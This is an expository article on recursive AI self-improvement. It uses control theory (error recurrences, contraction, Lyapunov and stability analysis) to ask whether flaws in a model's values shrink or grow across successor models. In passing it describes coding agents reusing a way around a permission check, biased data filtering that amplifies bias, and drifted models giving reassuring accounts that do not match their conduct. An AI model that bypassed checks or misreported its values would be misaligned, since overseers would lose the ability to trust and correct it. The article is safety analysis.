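# When recursive AI improvement shrinks or amplifies errors in values

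## Self-improvement loops and value error

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build its successor, which then helps build the next. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term in its essay *When AI builds itself* for a system that could design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says current practice falls short of that. But partial forms are routine. Models write and filter training data, score other models' answers, and do a growing share of the research. Each of these activities gives one model some influence over a later model's aims and behavior, so a flaw in the earlier model's values can pass to the later one.

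Over many repetitions, such a flaw may fade, level off or grow. According to the Anthropic essay, well-aligned models might discover solutions to alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the intended aims) that people have not reached, or the rare misalignment of today's models "could compound as the models build their successors". Control theory, the engineering mathematics of feedback, has exact conditions for determining whether an error in a machine or circuit will fade, level off or grow, and some researchers have proposed treating successive AI systems in the same way. No theorem yet covers a real AI development pipeline, but researchers can use the mathematics to state precisely what would have to hold for value errors to stay small.

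### How one model shapes the next

A generation is one pass of the loop, from a model to the successor it helped to train, judge or design, and a lineage is a chain of such models. The most obvious way for a value error to pass down a lineage is through training data. A language model's behavior derives largely from the text it learned from, so a model that writes or selects text for its successor also shapes how the successor behaves. Quintin Pope, who set out a research agenda on the subject with Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, gives the example of a model with a slight bias against some demographic group. When developers ask it to remove "factually implausible" texts from a training set, it keeps a few too many texts hostile to the group and discards a few too many favorable ones. The next model learns from this data, becomes more biased, and then filters the data for its own successor.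 The same mechanism could strengthen any mild preference, including a political attitude or a taste in prose.

Scoring can also amplify errors. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. When the judge is a model, training reinforces the preferences built into its scores. Pope suggests that a model whose early training favored one style as "high quality" could earn reward for that style, use it more, and gradually lose the ability to write in others.

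Ordinary distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same system. In one version, developers give a model extra context, such as a set of instructions, and record its answers. They then train it to give those answers without the context. The model learns whatever behavior the context brought out, along with any quirks in the answers. Experimenters have repeated this procedure to see which tendencies survive.

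Models can also do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten kinds of misconduct in another model, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained the target model for about half an hour on one processor, and used the benchmark scores to guide its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The experiment used public benchmarks to define success.

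Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe these routes with a single scheme. An updater generates candidate changes, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and the system carries the chosen change into its next state. They illustrate why the last step matters with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One agent uses the trick once and retains nothing, so the trick cannot affect later generations. The other stores it as a reusable skill, receives a high score for the task and reuses it, and a model that later trains on its work may inherit the shortcut.

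Published figures partly show how much of AI development already runs through such loops. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this estimate, which is based on ratings by the company's own models, alongside figures on the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. The Reuters report in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the earlier figure as 1% in March, and adds that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and that Claude operated fully autonomously in none of the work measured. These shares give some indication of how many channels of influence exist, but they don't show whether errors grow or shrink as they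 pass through.

### What value error measures

Value error, written e_n for generation n, measures how far a model's aims or conduct are from the intended ones. It has no natural unit, so someone has to choose one. A developer might use a fixed set of test situations and calculate the share in which the model deceives its user or exceeds its permissions. A value error of 0.05 would then mean misconduct in 5% of the situations.

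Reducing values to one number loses a lot of information. A model that flatters in five cases and a model that sabotages its task in five cases get the same score, though hardly anyone would consider them equally dangerous, and a successor might inherit one tendency more readily than the other. An average can also hide a rare and severe failure, and tests of conduct may miss an aim that shows itself only in situations the testers did not anticipate. Claiming that each generation multiplies the error by 0.8 also requires a scale on which "20% less" has a definite meaning, which is more than is needed to rank two models.

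Measured drift also depends on the reference point. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improving models, gives each cycle separate scores for solution quality, compliance with safety and format constraints, and "alignment drift". The drift score compares the current model with the first one in the series, because comparing it with its immediate predecessor could miss a change that builds up over many small steps. This design is reasonable, but distance from the first model equals value error only if the first model had the intended values. If the first model's values were flawed and every later model preserves them, the drift score stays at zero while the value error remains constant.

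Value error also differs from loss of capability. A model that trains repeatedly on generated text can lose the rarer parts of the original distribution (model collapse), and a model that learns new tasks can lose old skills (catastrophic forgetting). Gong and colleagues caution that neither necessarily violates a safety constraint. For example, a model may become worse at French but remain just as honest. A model may also improve on every task while a previously reliable constraint weakens, which is more worrying.

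Even an exact measure of how fast AI capabilities are growing would be compatible with either stable or unstable values. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press. The estimate is uncertain, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

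Pretraining loss, a common measure of capability, tracks how well a raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, in which developers teach a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two lineages of models could therefore have identical loss curves and very different value errors. Kaplan concludes that, because alignment is uncertain, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

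Speed may still affect values indirectly. If faster progress brings successors more often, any growth in error happens sooner. Faster progress can also strain the checks on each generation. *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

### A simple recurrence

The simplest model of a loop assumes that each generation does two things to value error. It multiplies the existing error by a fixed factor g, the loop gain, and it adds a fixed amount of new error d, the disturbance:

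e_(n+1) = g e_n + d

The loop gain is the net effect of a full pass on an inherited flaw, including amplification and repair. The disturbance consists of errors that a generation would introduce even if its predecessor had been perfect, such as those caused by a badly specified reward.

If the first model has a value error of 0.05, each generation adds 0.02, and the loop gain is 0.8, then the next model has an error of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.06. Repeating this step gives the values below, where only the gain differs between columns.

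| Generation | g = 0.8 | g = 1 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.150 | 0.203 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.448 |
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.450 | 1.482 |

After one generation, the three columns are close together. After twenty, the error has settled near 0.10 in the first, risen to 0.45 in the second, and reached about 1.48 in the third. If the measure is a share of test cases, it cannot exceed 1, so the last figure can't be taken literally, and the linear rule must fail by the seventeenth generation at the latest, when the computed error first passes 1. The third column does show that the error keeps growing for as long as the rule holds.

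The general formula comes from applying the rule repeatedly. After two generations the error is g²e_0 + gd + d, and after n generations it is

e_n = g^n e_0 + d(1 + g + g² + … + g^(n−1))

When g is at least 0 and below 1, the first term shrinks toward zero, and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − g). The original error disappears from the result, leaving the error floor

e* = d/(1 − g)

The same value is the loop's fixed point, the error e* that the loop leaves unchanged. Solving e* = g e* + d gives e* = d/(1 − g). Subtracting the fixed-point equation from the recurrence gives e_(n+1) − e* = g(e_n − e*), so each generation multiplies the distance to the floor e* by g. With g = 0.8 and d = 0.02, the floor is 0.02/0.2 = 0.10.

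When g = 1, the total error does not settle at a floor. Old errors persist in full and each generation adds new error d, so the total after n generations is e_0 + nd. When g is above 1, the old errors also grow.

In practice, the gain and disturbance will vary between generations. Even so, if no generation has a gain above g or a disturbance above d, the error never exceeds the curve computed from g and d. This guarantee requires both limits to hold for future models too, including ones more capable than any tested so far.

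Recurring errors can come from either term. Gong and colleagues note that similar failures in several descendants do not by themselves establish transmission, because the failures may have a common cause. A faulty benchmark that misleads every generation equally contributes to d, whereas a bias that each model passes on through its data contributes to g. A fixed but biased judge contributes to d because it pushes each generation in the same direction, while a judge that developers revise using the outputs it previously selected may contribute to g by reinforcing its own blind spots.

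### Bounded error may still be too large

A loop with a gain below 1 keeps value error under some finite limit, however many generations follow. The error can still grow within that limit. In the first column of the table, the loop is stable but doubles the initial error, because the starting model's error was below the floor and its successors' error rose to it.

The long-run error can be zero only if the disturbance is zero. If each generation adds 0.02, even a loop that erased every inherited flaw (g = 0) would leave an error of 0.02. This floor rises steeply as the gain nears 1. With the same disturbance, it is 0.2 for g = 0.9, 0.4 for g = 0.95 and 2 for g = 0.99. On a measure that cannot exceed 1, a limit of 2 does not rule out any error.

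Whether an error is acceptable depends on a tolerance, which is not a mathematical result but a judgement about what the system will do and how much harm a failure would cause. If the tolerance is 0.03 and the gain is 0.8, the disturbance must be at most 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 per generation to keep the floor within the tolerance. For a short run, stability may not determine which loop is better. A loop with g = 1 and d = 0.001 has no floor, yet an initial error of 0.05 grows to only 0.07 after twenty generations, which is better than the stable loop in the table. This advantage would disappear after about fifty generations.

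### Supervising AIs that improve AIs

Pope, Dudney and Engeler anticipated much of this problem in an agenda written when GPT-4 was a leading model, though they did not use the language of control theory. They distinguish a model's first-order values, its ability to satisfy human preferences in a single interaction, from its second-order values, its ability to stay aligned over many rounds of interaction and learning. Developers mostly train for first-order values. That could be insufficient because, in the recurrence, a low e_0 has no effect on the eventual floor, which depends on g and d.

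The agenda divides improvement into changes to training data and changes to training algorithms, including a network's architecture (its internal layout). It tentatively treats improvement through data as the greater threat to values, for three reasons. The most substantial is that architectural changes seem "value neutral". Replacing one type of network with another may make a model better at learning from its context but is unlikely to make it more hostile to users, whereas data shapes conduct directly. Human values, similarly, seem to come more from experience and reward circuitry than from the relative sizes of brain regions, though the agenda concedes that inherited reward circuitry blurs the comparison. The second reason is that models of the time were far from human level at AI research but already competent at simple data curation, so supervising data work seemed more urgent. The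 third is that existing alignment methods seemed likely to keep working when the architecture changed, perhaps after some tuning.

Later developments have weakened the argument about priorities. Claude now leads a substantial share of one company's research, and the agents that Chen and colleagues tested proposed training methods as well as data. The claim of value neutrality is stronger for architecture in the narrow sense than for training algorithms as a whole, because the agenda counts loss functions among those algorithms, and a loss function determines what training rewards or penalizes. An AI researcher that redesigns the training objective could alter a successor's values without changing any training documents. Because Chen and colleagues' agents could change both method and data, their overall results do not show which matters more.

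Pope also warns that repeated training on self-selected data could cause semantic drift, in which a model's words no longer mean what they used to. This would affect the measurement of values, because people direct and inspect language models through words. As a mild precedent, Pope cites reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which can make a model's final answers more accurate while its written reasoning contains more mistakes. After substantial drift, a lineage of models might give reassuring answers about its values that no longer match its conduct.

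The agenda proposed two projects in response. One would develop benchmarks for stable self-modification, so that developers could stop a training run that went wrong. The other would compare a model with its fine-tuned successor without deciding in advance what to look for. Researchers would sample many interactions from both models, group the texts by concept, and have another model label the groups. If 90% of the texts in a group labeled "positive statements about geese" came from the successor, that would suggest that training had made it more positive about geese. The method does not address value drift directly, but Pope describes it as a way to detect changes in behavior that may accompany such drift.

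## How contraction shrinks inherited differences

The recurrence e_(n+1) = g e_n + d assumes a fixed loop gain. Contraction is a weaker requirement that leads to similar conclusions. The loop contracts if one pass through it shrinks the distance between any two models that might enter it by at least some fixed proportion.

### The Banach fixed-point theorem

The central result is a theorem that the mathematician Stefan Banach stated in 1922. In plain words, a contracting loop leaves exactly one state unchanged, and every lineage ends up there wherever it starts. In symbols, let x be the state of a model (whichever features of its aims or conduct someone is tracking), f(x) the state of its successor, and D(x, y) the distance between two states. Suppose that for some number c below 1,

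D(f(x), f(y)) ≤ c D(x, y) for all x and y

Then f has a unique fixed point x*, and a lineage that starts at x_0 satisfies

D(x_n, x*) ≤ c^n D(x_0, x*)

*A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) states the theorem in this form, with the technical requirement that the space of states be complete, meaning that it has no gaps where the limit of a sequence should be.

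The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest c for which applying f never multiplies the distance between two models by more than c. If this constant is below 1, f is a contraction. For f(x) = gx + d with a positive gain g, the constant is g. So c bounds the factor by which the difference between two models changes at each step, much as the loop gain is the factor by which an error changes.

The proof adds up the distances the lineage moves. The first generation moves it D(x_1, x_0), and each later move is at most c times the one before. All the moves after generation n add up to at most c^n/(1 − c) times the first. This bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the states get closer together and converge to a limit x*. The map f leaves x* unchanged because it sends nearby states to nearby states. If y* is also a fixed point, then D(x*, y*) = D(f(x*), f(y*)) ≤ c D(x*, y*), which is possible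 only if the distance is zero, so y* = x*.

The same sum gives the bound D(x_0, x*) ≤ D(x_1, x_0)/(1 − c). Suppose a model and its successor differ by only 0.01. The model may still be up to 0.05 from the fixed point x* if c = 0.8, and up to 1.0 from it if c = 0.99. Two nearly identical generations are therefore weak evidence that a lineage has settled, unless there is separate reason to believe that c is well below 1.

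A contraction has to shrink the gap between every pair of starting points by at least the same proportion. The rule f(x) = x + 1/x, for x of at least 1, brings every pair closer together, but by a smaller proportion as x grows. It has no fixed point. A lineage that starts at 1 moves to 2, 2.5 and 2.9, and eventually passes any limit.

### New errors in every generation

Now suppose that each generation also adds a disturbance, so that it lands up to a distance d from where the undisturbed loop would have put it. The direct route from x_(n+1) to x* is no longer than the detour through f(x_n), which gives

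D(x_(n+1), x*) ≤ D(x_(n+1), f(x_n)) + D(f(x_n), f(x*)) ≤ d + c D(x_n, x*)

Repeating this step n times produces

D(x_n, x*) ≤ c^n D(x_0, x*) + d(1 − c^n)/(1 − c)

With c = 0.8 and d = 0.02, the long-run bound is 0.10, the same as the error floor of the simple recurrence. The bound also holds when the disturbances change direction from one generation to the next. Such a lineage may never settle, but it will eventually stay within about 0.10 of x*.

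### From one number to many

An error in one aspect of a model's conduct can cause an error in another. Suppose a model's error has two components, first the flattery in its answers and second a bias toward flattery when it scores other models' answers. Suppose also that the successor's flattery equals half the current flattery plus twice the current scoring bias, and that the scoring bias halves. The Jacobian is the table of how much each current component contributes to each of the successor's components.

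| | Per unit of current flattery | Per unit of current scoring bias |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successor's flattery | 0.5 | 2 |
| Successor's scoring bias | 0 | 0.5 |

In this example, the table is the same at every state. In general, the influences vary with the state, so the Jacobian J(x) describes the loop only near x. There, the loop turns a small difference δx into roughly J(x)δx.

Such a table is commonly summarized by a single number, either an eigenvalue or the norm. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the table scales a difference whose direction it preserves. Both eigenvalues here are 0.5, which suggests that errors halve in each generation. The norm is the largest factor by which the table can lengthen any difference in a single pass. With length measured in the usual way (the square root of the sum of the squared components), the norm here is about 2.12. The textbook *Dynamic Programming*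 (2024) shows that a linear map contracts whenever its norm is below 1, a condition this loop fails by a wide margin.

### An error that grows before it dies away

The loop starts with no flattery and a scoring bias of 1. The table below shows the two components and the length of the error, measured both in the ordinary way and with the scoring bias multiplied by 8.

| Generation | Flattery | Scoring bias | Ordinary length | Length with bias × 8 |
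|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.02 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.51 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.063 | 1.002 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Measured by ordinary length, the error doubles in one generation and stays above its starting size for four. But the scoring bias shrinks throughout, and once it is gone, nothing replenishes the flattery. A developer who stopped after the first generation would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the loop was unstable.

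On the reweighted scale, the norm of the table is about 0.64, so any error shrinks by at least 36% in every generation. The weight of 8 is the total flattery that one unit of scoring bias causes over all later generations (2 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + … = 8). Any weight above about 2.7 also brings the norm below 1. Early growth therefore doesn't prove that a loop is unstable, and the result of a single-step test can depend on how the test weights one kind of error against another.

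The eigenvalues don't limit how large the temporary growth can be. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that a matrix with every eigenvalue below 1 in size can still amplify an error by an arbitrarily large factor before the error decays. Changing the 2 in the example to 200 raises the peak to about 200 and leaves both eigenvalues at 0.5. Such growth cannot occur in a "normal" matrix, which stretches along directions at right angles to each other. It comes from one-way influence, like that of scoring bias on flattery. *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026) notes that a matrix of this form with an eigenvalue of size exactly 1 has unbounded powers, so the growth is no longer temporary. If both 0.5s became 1s, one unit of scoring bias would add 2 units of flattery in every generation.

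Temporary growth also raises the long-run error when new errors keep arriving. Suppose each generation adds 0.02 of scoring bias. The loop then settles at 0.04 of scoring bias and 0.16 of flattery, an error of length about 0.165. If errors only halved each generation, that length would be 0.04. It is larger because, in any generation, several earlier disturbances are still near their peak.

Eigenvalues are a less reliable guide to whether errors shrink if the development process changes between generations. Suppose odd generations follow the table above and even generations follow its mirror image, in which flattery adds to scoring bias at a rate of 2 and scoring bias adds nothing to flattery. Both tables have eigenvalues of 0.5, yet the worst error now grows about 4.5-fold every two generations. To show that a changing process is stable, one needs a single measure of error that every version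 of the process shrinks.

### Contraction metrics

Lohmiller and Slotine turned this kind of reweighting into a general method in 1998. Their contraction metrics allow the weights to vary with the state and over time, which suits loops whose Jacobian also varies. The condition for a loop that moves in separate steps, as successive generations do, is

‖Θ_(n+1)(x_(n+1)) J_n(x_n) Θ_n(x_n)^(−1)‖ ≤ c < 1

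Here x_n is the state of generation n, J_n(x_n) is the Jacobian at that state, and the double bars denote the norm. The matrix Θ_n(x_n) converts a small difference from ordinary units into weighted ones, and its inverse converts it back. Read from right to left, the formula takes a difference in weighted units, converts it to ordinary units, passes it through the loop, and converts the result into the weighted units that apply at the new state. Every small difference, at every state, must shrink to at most c times its size in weighted units. In the example, Θ was the same everywhere, with 1 and 8 on its diagonal. If all the weights are 1 and the loop does not change over time, the condition reduces to the ordinary contraction mapping theorem, as *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* points out.

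The contraction metric is the matrix M = ΘᵀΘ, where Θᵀ is Θ with its rows and columns swapped. The squared weighted length of a small difference δx is δxᵀMδx. The metric's weights must stay between two fixed positive limits. Otherwise, an error could seem to vanish only because its weight shrank toward zero.

A guarantee in weighted units is of little use to a developer whose tolerance is in ordinary ones. Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, give the price of converting back. Let x_n be a disturbed lineage, y_n an undisturbed one, and R the ratio of the largest weight in Θ to the smallest. Their theorem then implies

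‖x_n − y_n‖ ≤ R [c^n ‖x_0 − y_0‖ + d(1 − c^n)/(1 − c)]

With R = 8 and c = 0.64, this bound allows an error of 1 to grow to about 5.1 after one generation, although the true figure is 2.06. It guarantees that the error will be below 1 from the fifth generation on. For disturbances of 0.02, it gives a floor of about 0.44, which is a valid limit but a loose one, since a steady addition of scoring bias settles at 0.165. A heavier weight would not necessarily help, because multiplying the scoring bias by 100 improves c to 0.51 but raises R to 100.

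A suitable metric can be hard to find, and failing to find one is little evidence that none exists. Daskalakis and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, any loop that converges to a single fixed point from every starting point is a contraction in some metric. For example, power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's principal eigenvector, does not contract under any of the usual norms, but it does under a metric they construct.

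Under this converse, a suitable metric exists for every c between 0 and 1, so a developer could announce a contraction factor of 0.1 for almost any convergent loop. The number would be meaningless unless the developer also published the metric. Daskalakis and colleagues caution that the metric in an earlier converse theorem might have no relation to the distance of interest, and they design theirs to yield a bound in the original distance. The same care seems necessary for value error, because a metric that gave almost no weight to sabotage could make a loop look very stable. The tolerance should therefore come first, in units that reflect harm, and the metric should serve only as a step in the proof.

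### Agreement on the wrong values

Contraction makes lineages converge, but not necessarily to the intended values, because its definition doesn't include those values. For example, a model might be intended to admit that it is unsure in a share of 0.9 of its doubtful answers. In this example, the loop changes that share by the rule f(x) = 0.5x + 0.2, and one lineage starts exactly at the intended value while another starts far from it.

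| Generation | Lineage A | Lineage B | Gap between them | Value error of A | Value error of B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.250 | 0.400 | 0.250 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.325 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.575 |
| 3 | 0.463 | 0.363 | 0.100 | 0.438 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.381 | 0.050 | 0.469 | 0.519 |

The gap halves every time, as the theorem requires, and both lineages approach the fixed point of 0.4. This improves lineage B's values, but lineage A began with perfect values and loses them, because the loop removes inherited virtues as quickly as inherited flaws. The growing similarity of the two lineages is therefore not evidence that their values are good.

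How wrong the fixed point can be depends on how much one pass changes a model that already has the intended values. Call that model x° and the size of the change s = D(f(x°), x°). By the same argument that gave the bound for disturbances, the fixed point lies within s/(1 − c) of x°. In the table, one pass moves the perfect model by 0.25, so the bound is 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, exactly the distance from 0.9 to 0.4. Here s has the same role as the disturbance in the simple recurrence, so a contracting loop ends at the intended values only if it leaves a perfect model unchanged. Developers cannot test this directly because they have no perfect model to put through the loop.

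Slowing the loop down does not help either. *Dynamic Programming* describes a damped contraction, in which each new state blends the old state with the one the original loop would have produced. With an equal blend, the factor in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so each generation changes less and people have more time to notice a problem. But the damped loop also leaves unchanged any state that the original loop leaves unchanged, so the lineages still end at 0.4.

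Claims about contraction in AI systems therefore depend on which quantity contracts. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a contraction result for models that train on their own scores, but the quantity that contracts reflects a model's confidence in its top answer, and that answer may be wrong. Similarly, the "contractive regime" in *SAHOO* bounds drift from the starting model, whatever values that model had.

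### Local and global contraction

A loop may contract only near its fixed point. Daskalakis and colleagues note that several widely used iterative methods behave this way, at least in the metric that matters to their users, and that some have more than one fixed point. For example, between 0 and 0.4, the rule f(x) = x² multiplies differences by at most 0.8 and keeps values in that range, so Banach's theorem applies and every lineage that starts there converges to 0. A lineage that starts at 1.1 moves to 1.21, 1.46 and 2.14, and keeps growing.

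*Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (2026) defines a contraction region as a set of states where the contraction condition holds at every point. A guarantee also requires the loop to keep lineages inside the region. Temporary growth in the error makes this harder. In the flattery example, a scoring bias of 0.3 produces an error of ordinary length 0.62 one generation later. If the Jacobian were accurate only for errors shorter than 0.5, the lineage would already be outside the range for which recovery was calculated.

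Even if all the eigenvalues of the Jacobian are below 1 in size at every state, some starting points may never reach the fixed point. *A local but not global attractor for a Zn-symmetric map* (2012) discusses a map of the plane, due to Szlenk, that meets this condition. The origin is a fixed point that attracts everything near it, but the map also has a cycle of four states, as *Some open problems in low dimensional dynamical systems* (2020) records, so some starting points never reach the origin. The eigenvalue test does suffice when the Jacobian is triangular everywhere, meaning the components can be ordered so that influence runs only one way, as it does from scoring bias to flattery. A single contraction metric over the whole plane would also rule out such a cycle, because the states on it would have to move closer together with each pass, which is impossible if they return to the same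 places.

### Random and discontinuous training

Training the same model twice on the same data usually gives slightly different successors, because the order of the data and other details are random. The loop is then no longer a fixed map, and generally no single state stays the same from one generation to the next, but the distribution of states across many lineages can. One example is the rule X_(n+1) = aX_n + noise, where the noise is bell-shaped, independent in each generation and zero on average. If the noise has a variance of 1, *Empirical processes of dependent random variables* gives the variance of the long-run distribution as 1/(1 − a²). For a = 0.8 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the long-run standard deviation is about 0.033.

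That is well below the floor of 0.10 for a steady disturbance of 0.02, because random errors partly cancel. But bell-shaped noise has no largest value, so a lineage that runs long enough will eventually exceed any limit. Noise also keeps separate lineages from fully agreeing. Pham (2008) shows in *Analysis of Discrete and Hybrid Stochastic Systems by Nonlinear Contraction Theory* that the mean square distance between two lineages falls only to a constant. In the example, the typical gap is about 0.047, even for lineages that began with the same model. Tsukamoto and colleagues convert such mean square bounds into probabilities. By their method, the chance of a gap of 0.1 or more is at most 22% in any one generation once the loop has settled.

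The strength of the contraction may also be random. According to *An iterated random function with Lipschitz number one* (2025), Diaconis and Freedman showed that random maps which contract on average have a unique long-run distribution. Even with such maps, the average squared error can grow. Suppose each generation multiplies an error by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. In a lineage with equal numbers of each, the error falls by a quarter every two generations, so the typical lineage improves. But the average squared error across all lineages rises by 25% per generation, because a few lineages go through long runs of amplification. A developer who will deploy only one lineage should be concerned that it could be one of those few.

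Discontinuities are a more serious problem for the theorem. Developers often apply a threshold, for instance by adding corrective data only when a model fails a test, so two almost identical models can receive different training. Let x be the share of risky requests that a model declines, and f(x) the share that its successor declines. If f(x) = 0.5x + 0.1 below 0.5 and f(x) = 0.5x + 0.4 from 0.5 upward, each part of the rule halves differences. Yet a lineage that starts at 0.49 approaches 0.2, while one that starts at 0.51 approaches 0.8. If the rule still halves x but adds 0.4 below the threshold and nothing from the threshold upward, every lineage ends up alternating between about 0.27 and 0.53.

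Mathematicians call such rules piecewise contractions. Gaivão and Pires (2024), in *Multi-dimensional piecewise contractions are asymptotically periodic*, note that these rules can have many attracting cycles at once. They prove that in a broad class of them, for almost every placement of the thresholds, a lineage can end in only finitely many cycles. But *Asymptotically periodic piecewise contractions of the interval* (2013) gives an example with a fixed point exactly at the jump, where an arbitrarily small upward shift of the rule leaves no fixed point. In an ordinary contraction, a shift of size ε moves the fixed point by at most ε/(1 − c).

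## Lyapunov functions, safe regions and thresholds

Contraction is a demanding condition because it covers every pair of lineages. Showing that errors die away in a single lineage only requires finding one quantity that falls in every generation. Engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function, after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, who developed this method in the 1890s.

### Proving stability from a falling quantity

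Let x be a model's error, possibly with several components, and f(x) the error of its successor. Suppose that a model without errors has a successor without errors, so f(0) = 0. A Lyapunov function V is then a continuous function with

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(f(x)) ≤ V(x)

Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) prove in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* that errors then stay small if they start small enough. If V falls whenever the error isn't zero, and grows without limit as the error does, then every lineage's error shrinks to zero.

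The proof relies on how V changes, so it doesn't require calculating a lineage's path. The errors near zero for which V is at most some level c form a set. Because V never rises, a lineage that starts in this set stays in it. A lower c gives a smaller set, so small errors stay small. If V always falls, it must approach some limit, because it cannot go below zero. If that limit were 0.3, the lineage would stay among errors with V between 0.3 and its starting value. Within that set there is a smallest possible drop per generation, say 0.01, and repeated drops of at least that size would eventually take V below 0.3. The same argument rules out every other positive limit, so the limit must be zero.

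In the earlier example where scoring bias feeds flattery, let V = |F| + 8|B|, where F is the flattery and B the scoring bias. After one pass, V is at most

(0.5|F| + 2|B|) + 8 × 0.5|B| = 0.5|F| + 6|B|

which is at most 0.75 of its previous value. From a scoring bias of 1 and no flattery, V falls from 8 to 6, 4 and 2.5, even though flattery rises from 0 to 2 in the first generation. The same calculation works if scoring bias affects flattery through some complicated curve, as long as the curve never adds more than 2 units of flattery per unit of bias. There might then be no usable formula for the error at generation n, but V would still fall by a quarter each time.

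Finding V is the hard part. For loops whose errors shrink at a steady exponential rate, Bof and colleagues construct V by adding up the squared errors over a long run of future generations. In the flattery example, the total over all generations is about 13.2 for an initial scoring bias of 1, and it falls in each generation by the current squared error. But a developer can't calculate this total without knowing the lineage's future errors, so a Lyapunov function that is useful in advance has to come from some understanding of the training process.

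### Regions that a lineage cannot leave

Developers may only need errors to stay within a tolerance, not to vanish. To check this, they can look for an invariant region, a set of states whose successors are all also in the set. If V is a Lyapunov function, the states with V at most c form such a region, but a region can also be invariant without any Lyapunov function.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 for both flattery and scoring bias. The set of all models within the tolerance is not invariant, because a model at both limits has a successor with flattery of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, which is outside the tolerance. If the limit on scoring bias is lowered to 0.1, the successor's flattery is at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 and its scoring bias at most 0.05. This smaller region is invariant, even if each generation adds up to 0.02 to each error. A safe region can therefore require a much stricter limit on one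 error than its direct harm would justify, because that error causes others later.

Sontag (2021), in *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows*, uses functions that go to infinity at the edge of the permitted region, so the system cannot reach the edge as long as such a function does not rise. *SAHOO* has a similar aim but relies on monitoring. It requires that the drift score stay below a learned threshold in every improvement cycle and that explicit constraints continue to hold, and it says developers should pause a system at high risk of losing earlier gains. Monitoring can stop a lineage after a model crosses a limit, whereas a proof of invariance would show beforehand that no successor can cross it.

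### Input-to-state stability

A Lyapunov function for value error requires a perfect model to have a perfect successor. In practice each generation is likely to add some new error, so the most one can expect is that small disturbances cause small errors. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag made this precise as input-to-state stability. For a loop that moves in separate steps, *An Excursion-Theoretic Approach to Stability of Discrete-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2009) gives the definition as a bound of the form

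|e_n| ≤ ψ(|e_0|, n) + χ(d)

where d is the size of the largest disturbance. The term ψ covers the initial error and fades to zero as n grows. The term χ is zero when there is no disturbance and increases with d. In the simple recurrence with a gain g between 0 and 1, ψ is gⁿe_0 and χ is d/(1 − g), so the lasting error is proportional to the disturbance. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, presents the concept as a nonlinear generalization of such finite gains, and χ may then be a curve instead of a straight line.

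There is also a Lyapunov test, which a system passes if V shrinks by a fixed factor whenever the error is large relative to the disturbance. V may rise when the error is smaller. A developer therefore only has to show that training reliably corrects errors much larger than the new ones, not that it corrects tiny errors.

Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, notes that a linear system which settles without disturbances also stays bounded with them, but that a nonlinear system may not. Limited capacity for repair is enough to cause this failure. Suppose that in each generation people can remove half of a model's error, but never more than 0.03 because their time is limited. Without disturbances, any error shrinks toward zero. If each generation adds 0.02 of new error, the total settles at 0.04. If each adds 0.04, the total eventually grows by 0.01 per generation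 without limit, which a test with only small disturbances would not reveal.

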